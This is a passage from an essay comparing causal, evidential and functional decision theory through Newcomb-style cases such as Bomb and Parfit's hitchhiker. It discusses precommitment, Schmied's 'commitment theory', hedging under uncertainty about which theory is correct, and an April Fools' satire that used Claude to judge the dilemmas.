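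Elias Schmied, a writer on decision theory, raised a different objection in July 2026, using a form of counterfactual mugging in which Omega bets on a digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. Suppose you already know the digit when you first hear of the bet, so you know you have lost. A disposition to pay can't benefit you in any world you consider possible, so global CDT rejects the disposition as well as the act. It would have approved of the disposition only if you had considered the matter before you knew the digit. Updateless decision theory can recommend paying even if you had never thought about it. This difference counts against global CDT only if you should pay, and many people who would pay the hitchhiker's driver would not pay Omega.

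### Whether a theory should recommend itself

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from precommitment relies on the claims that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and that an act you would rationally have bound yourself to perform doesn't need to be justified again when the time comes.

The case looks stronger if we compare the person's earlier and later selves. We normally defer to whoever knows more. The hitchhiker in the city knows everything she knew in the desert and more, and she wants the same things. Yet her earlier self would pay to prevent her later self from making the decision. It seems at least one of them must be reasoning badly.

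A causal decision theorist can answer that neither the earlier self nor the later one is irrational. They have the same goals, but only the earlier self can still affect what the driver sees in her face. This seems a good answer for the hitchhiker. It works less well for counterfactual mugging, where the earlier self would want to commit because she doesn't yet know how the coin will land.

No sensible decision theory can recommend its own adoption in every situation, since someone might punish people for holding it. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog gives milder examples of the drawbacks of adopting functional decision theory (FDT). One is that academic philosophers will think you are silly, which will make you sad. Another is that Bentham's Bulldog would lose the fun of arguing with FDT's followers.

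Self-endorsement is therefore a reasonable requirement only where the rewards depend on what people choose and not on which theory they hold. This condition is close to the one that limits the theory to "fair" problems, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't define. Even in those cases, Parfit would say that a theory can be true although people do better not to believe it.

### Causal theorists who accept inconsistency

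James Joyce and Simon Burgess accept that an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) will want to bind her later self, and that her later self will regret being bound. Arif Ahmed argues that this attitude is unstable. As Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a discussion of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the simplest argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose a single act if you know it leaves you worse off than another you can identify. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates the second principle.

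In one of his cases, you first decide whether to press a button and then whether to accept a bet. Someone has already predicted whether you would press. Ahmed assumes that you should accept the bet when it comes, which gives these totals:

| | Predicted that you would press | Predicted that you wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then accept the bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then accept the bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

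EDT recommends leaving the button alone. CDT's advice depends on what you think the prediction was. Suppose you expect to press, and so give only a 10% chance to the prediction that you wouldn't. Not pressing is then worth:

0.1 × $0.50 − 0.9 × $1.50 = −$1.30

Pressing costs only 50 cents, so you press the button, accept the bet and lose 50 cents for certain. You could have lost nothing by leaving the button alone and refusing the bet.

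A causal theorist can reply that you chose as well as you could at each stage. When you decided about the button, you could only predict what you would do about the bet. The whole sequence was never one of your options, which is a principled reason for applying the rule to acts and not to sequences. Schwarz also notes that CDT seems to allow you to avoid the loss by leaving the button alone, because if you are confident you were predicted not to press, not pressing has the higher causal expected utility. Still, two-boxers who point out that one-boxers knowingly give up $1,000 have to accept that following their own theory can lead someone to knowingly lose money in two steps.

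*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which following CDT loses money on average in a single choice, then extends it to a sure loss over two choices. The single-choice case is more awkward for causal theorists because they can't blame the loss on a failure to coordinate with a later self.

These cases show that following CDT has a drawback, but they don't establish that the person in Bomb should take Left. She may prefer a theory that leaves her open to an occasional swindle over one that requires her to burn.

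### Loyalty to a past self

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which also introduced Bomb, Schmied suggests that FDT's defenders stop calling its strangest acts rational. Under this proposal, they would say that they had always been studying which commitments a person should make and what those commitments cover, rather than decision theory.

The essay starts with blackmail by a near-perfect predictor who threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse, if you can. Since you don't know which situations of this kind you will meet, you could make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this "the great commitment", invites the reader to make it, and then says that anyone who did so has in effect become a follower of FDT. On this view, decision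 theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

Schmied imagines what it would be like to live by the commitment. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker thinks that paying is obviously irrational and wishes she could leave, but she can't imagine leaving without paying. She realises this is why she was rescued. The person facing Bomb* weeps, curses the dead predictor and reaches for the Right box, but stops with her hand inches away. She decides that bad luck doesn't entitle her to betray her past self, and takes Left.

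This gives the person choosing a motive she can feel, which the calculation from the prior does not. Unlike the automaton Schwarz described, Schmied's character deliberates for well over an hour and could take the other box. She burns because she cares more about staying loyal to her earlier self than about staying alive. If she values loyalty that highly, even CDT can recommend Left. Schmied thinks people make small commitments of this kind whenever they resolve to get up early, and treats it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep one if it meant dying.

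The argument for making the great commitment is weaker than it looks. Schmied calls it tautological that you should commit to whatever it would be good to have committed to. But a commitment made today can influence only future predictions, and the predictor in Bomb* is long dead. Schmied replies in a footnote that hardly anyone has been predicting us closely enough for this to matter. That is true in real life, but the predictor in Bomb* did make such a prediction. Unless the chooser committed before he studied her, her commitment did nothing to keep the bomb out of the box.

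One of Schmied's readers objected that the proposal concedes the argument over what "rational" means, which the reader considered more important than making the advice easier to accept. The reader thought nobody should agree that we ought to make our future selves irrational before ruling out the simpler account that we should always do what is rational. The reader also feared that a framing chosen to win people over would leave them more confused later.

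Schmied answered that rationality might have two parts. One is how an agent evaluates her options, where CDT and EDT differ, and the other is whether she updates on what she observes. MacDermott and colleagues had already separated these two questions, so the suggestion isn't far-fetched. But the two parts recommend opposite actions to the person looking at the bomb, and she still has to know which to follow.

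Another reader wrote a different ending. The person reasons that the predictor knows her better than she knows herself, so the bomb is evidence that her commitment was weaker than she believed. Ashamed, she takes the Right box and spends a week picking glitter out of the carpet. This ending is more realistic. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times shows bombs almost only to people whose resolve would fail. Even if she had thought her resolve had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, seeing the bomb should make her almost certain that she will take Right.

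Schmied thinks commitment theory ultimately fails too, because nobody can keep metaphysics out of decision theory. Anyone who claims that taking Left is *correct*, and not just faithful to a commitment, has to explain what status the other possibilities have once the agent can see which one is actual.

### Acting under uncertainty about the theories

A person who finds each side partly convincing still has to choose between taking one box and taking both. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that she should hedge. If two theories disagree, and far more is at stake according to one of them, it can be reasonable to follow that one even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

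They support this with two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are medicine and chewing gum. In the first, the closed box holds a cure for a million people if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and the open box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes risks a million lives for some gum. In the second, the open box holds a cure for a million people, and the closed box holds another such cure and the gum if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Taking only the closed box now risks a million lives, and the only expected gain under EDT is the gum. Most people will want to take one box in the first case and both in the second, although EDT recommends one box each time and CDT recommends both. MacAskill and colleagues mention a study in which participants were also more inclined to take one box when more was at stake under EDT than under CDT.

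In another of their examples, you are about to make a choice on which several lives depend, and for $5 you can buy a book, sent back from the year 10,000, that proves beyond doubt which decision theory is correct. Buying it seems sensible, but each theory, taken alone, implies that the $5 would be wasted, because you could simply do what that theory recommends. The book is worth buying only if your uncertainty about the theories should affect what you do.

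The same method applies to someone who has 90% confidence in CDT and 10% in FDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, FDT values one box at $990,000 and two at $11,000, a difference of $979,000. CDT values two boxes at $1,000 more than one. Weighting each difference by her confidence in the theory gives:

In favour of one box: 0.10 × $979,000 = $97,900

In favour of two boxes: 0.90 × $1,000 = $900

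She takes one box, and would do so as long as her confidence in FDT was above about 0.1%.

In Bomb, the stakes are the other way round. FDT says that taking Left is better by about $100, the price of the Right box. CDT says that taking Right is better by nearly the whole cost of burning to death. If that is as bad for her as losing $10 million, the weighted differences are:

In favour of Left: 0.10 × $100 = $10

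In favour of Right: 0.90 × $9,999,900 = about $9 million

She takes Right, and would need to be more than 99.999% confident in FDT before she took Left.

The result is attractive because the hedger takes one box and doesn't burn, and she also pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which is hard to combine with the other two verdicts. She pays because being someone who pays is worth about $979,000 under FDT, while keeping the money is worth $1,000 under CDT. A good predictor will foresee that she won't choose to burn, so she will nearly always find a bomb in Left and lose $100, which seems a reasonable price for getting all three verdicts.

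The sums assume that a dollar at stake under one theory counts the same as a dollar at stake under another. MacAskill and colleagues defend this assumption for EDT and CDT. The two theories assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use, so they can share a single scale of value.

FDT is harder to fit onto the scale, because it doesn't update. Suppose an agent thought yesterday that the chance of rain today was one in a thousand, and it is now raining. Under CDT, an umbrella is worth $10 to her. Under a theory that doesn't update, a policy of carrying an umbrella when it rains is worth only one cent, because it helps in one case out of a thousand. The theories give the same advice about umbrellas, so to make their stakes match, she has to multiply the one cent by a thousand.

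In Bomb, it isn't clear which multiplier to use. People who would take Right almost always see a bomb, so their multiplier is about one and the calculation above stands. People who would take Left see a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, so for them the $10 in favour of Left becomes $10²⁵, which outweighs any ordinary estimate of how bad burning is. Each multiplier supports itself, since a hedger who starts with the first takes Right and one who starts with the second takes Left. The sensible-looking verdict, to take Right, therefore depends on a choice of scale that the argument for hedging doesn't determine. The verdict in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is safer because the agent hasn't seen anything that the theories treat differently.

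MacAskill and colleagues argue that hedging can lead an altruist to follow EDT even when she is almost certain it is wrong. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many people similar to her who face similar choices. Under EDT, her choice is evidence about all of theirs, so the stakes grow with their number, while under CDT they stay the same. Suppose a choice would save nine extra lives according to EDT but lose one according to CDT. With 1,000 people choosing alike, EDT's figure becomes 9,000 lives while CDT's remains one, so even 0.02% confidence in EDT is enough to favor that choice. They add that the argument works equally well for FDT. Some readers will take this as a reason to distrust hedging, since it can make someone act on a theory she almost entirely rejects.

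They also leave two problems open. The first is that someone unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. They don't think anyone can completely rule out the rival view that you should just follow the theory you find most plausible. The second problem is what "should" means in the advice to hedge. CDT and FDT are both already meant to be accounts of what it is rational to do, so the advice must use the word in some further sense. They conclude only that hedging is plausible enough to be worth exploring.

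### When a foolish-looking verdict counts

If people's intuitions follow the stakes, it is risky to reject a theory because its advice looks foolish in one dramatic case. *VDT: a solution to decision theory*, a satire that appeared on LessWrong on 1 April 2025, makes fun of testing theories this way. It lists nine dilemmas, including Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Bomb, and concludes that no existing theory handles them all. It then introduces "Vibe Decision Theory", which says to choose whatever has the best vibes, as judged by Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude favoured paying the hitchhiker's driver, cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and declined to take part in commitment races. The satire reports that Claude gave the reasonable answer every time, after the prompts were adjusted to stop it "refusing or being silly".

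Asking Claude would be hard to beat if decision theory aimed only to match our verdicts. But one reader of *VDT* replied that we want a formal theory precisely because we suspect our intuitions are sometimes wrong. Another distinguished verdicts about particular cases from views about why one act is better than another. Asking Claude may reproduce the verdicts, but it doesn't test the reasons behind them. Readers also disagreed about which answers were reasonable. One said they would take the Left box and die, and another thought we would probably want to build AIs that did the same.

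Every theory in this dispute gives some advice that looks foolish. A hitchhiker who follows CDT is left in the desert, someone who follows EDT pays the sender of the termite letter, and someone who follows FDT walks into the fire. So a single bad-looking verdict can't refute a theory. It counts for more if it still looks bad in a less extreme version of the case, because the reaction is then less likely to come from horror, disbelief in the predictor or an unconscious hedge.

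Bomb seems to pass this test fairly well. Suppose the bomb is replaced with a $197 fine and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT favours Left by about $97, and CDT favours Right by $97 once you have seen the fine. The stakes are equal and nobody dies, but FDT still recommends paying $197 instead of $100, which most people would probably still think foolish.

The same test applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver charges $1,000 and the ride is worth only about $2,031 to the hitchhiker. Under FDT, being someone who pays is then worth about $1,000 more to her than being someone who doesn't, and under CDT, keeping the money is worth $1,000. Many people would probably say she should still pay. FDT treats the two cases alike, so someone who would pay the driver but not the $197 fine needs to find a difference between them. An obvious one is that the hitchhiker gave her word to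 a person who helped her, whereas nobody is waiting for the fine.
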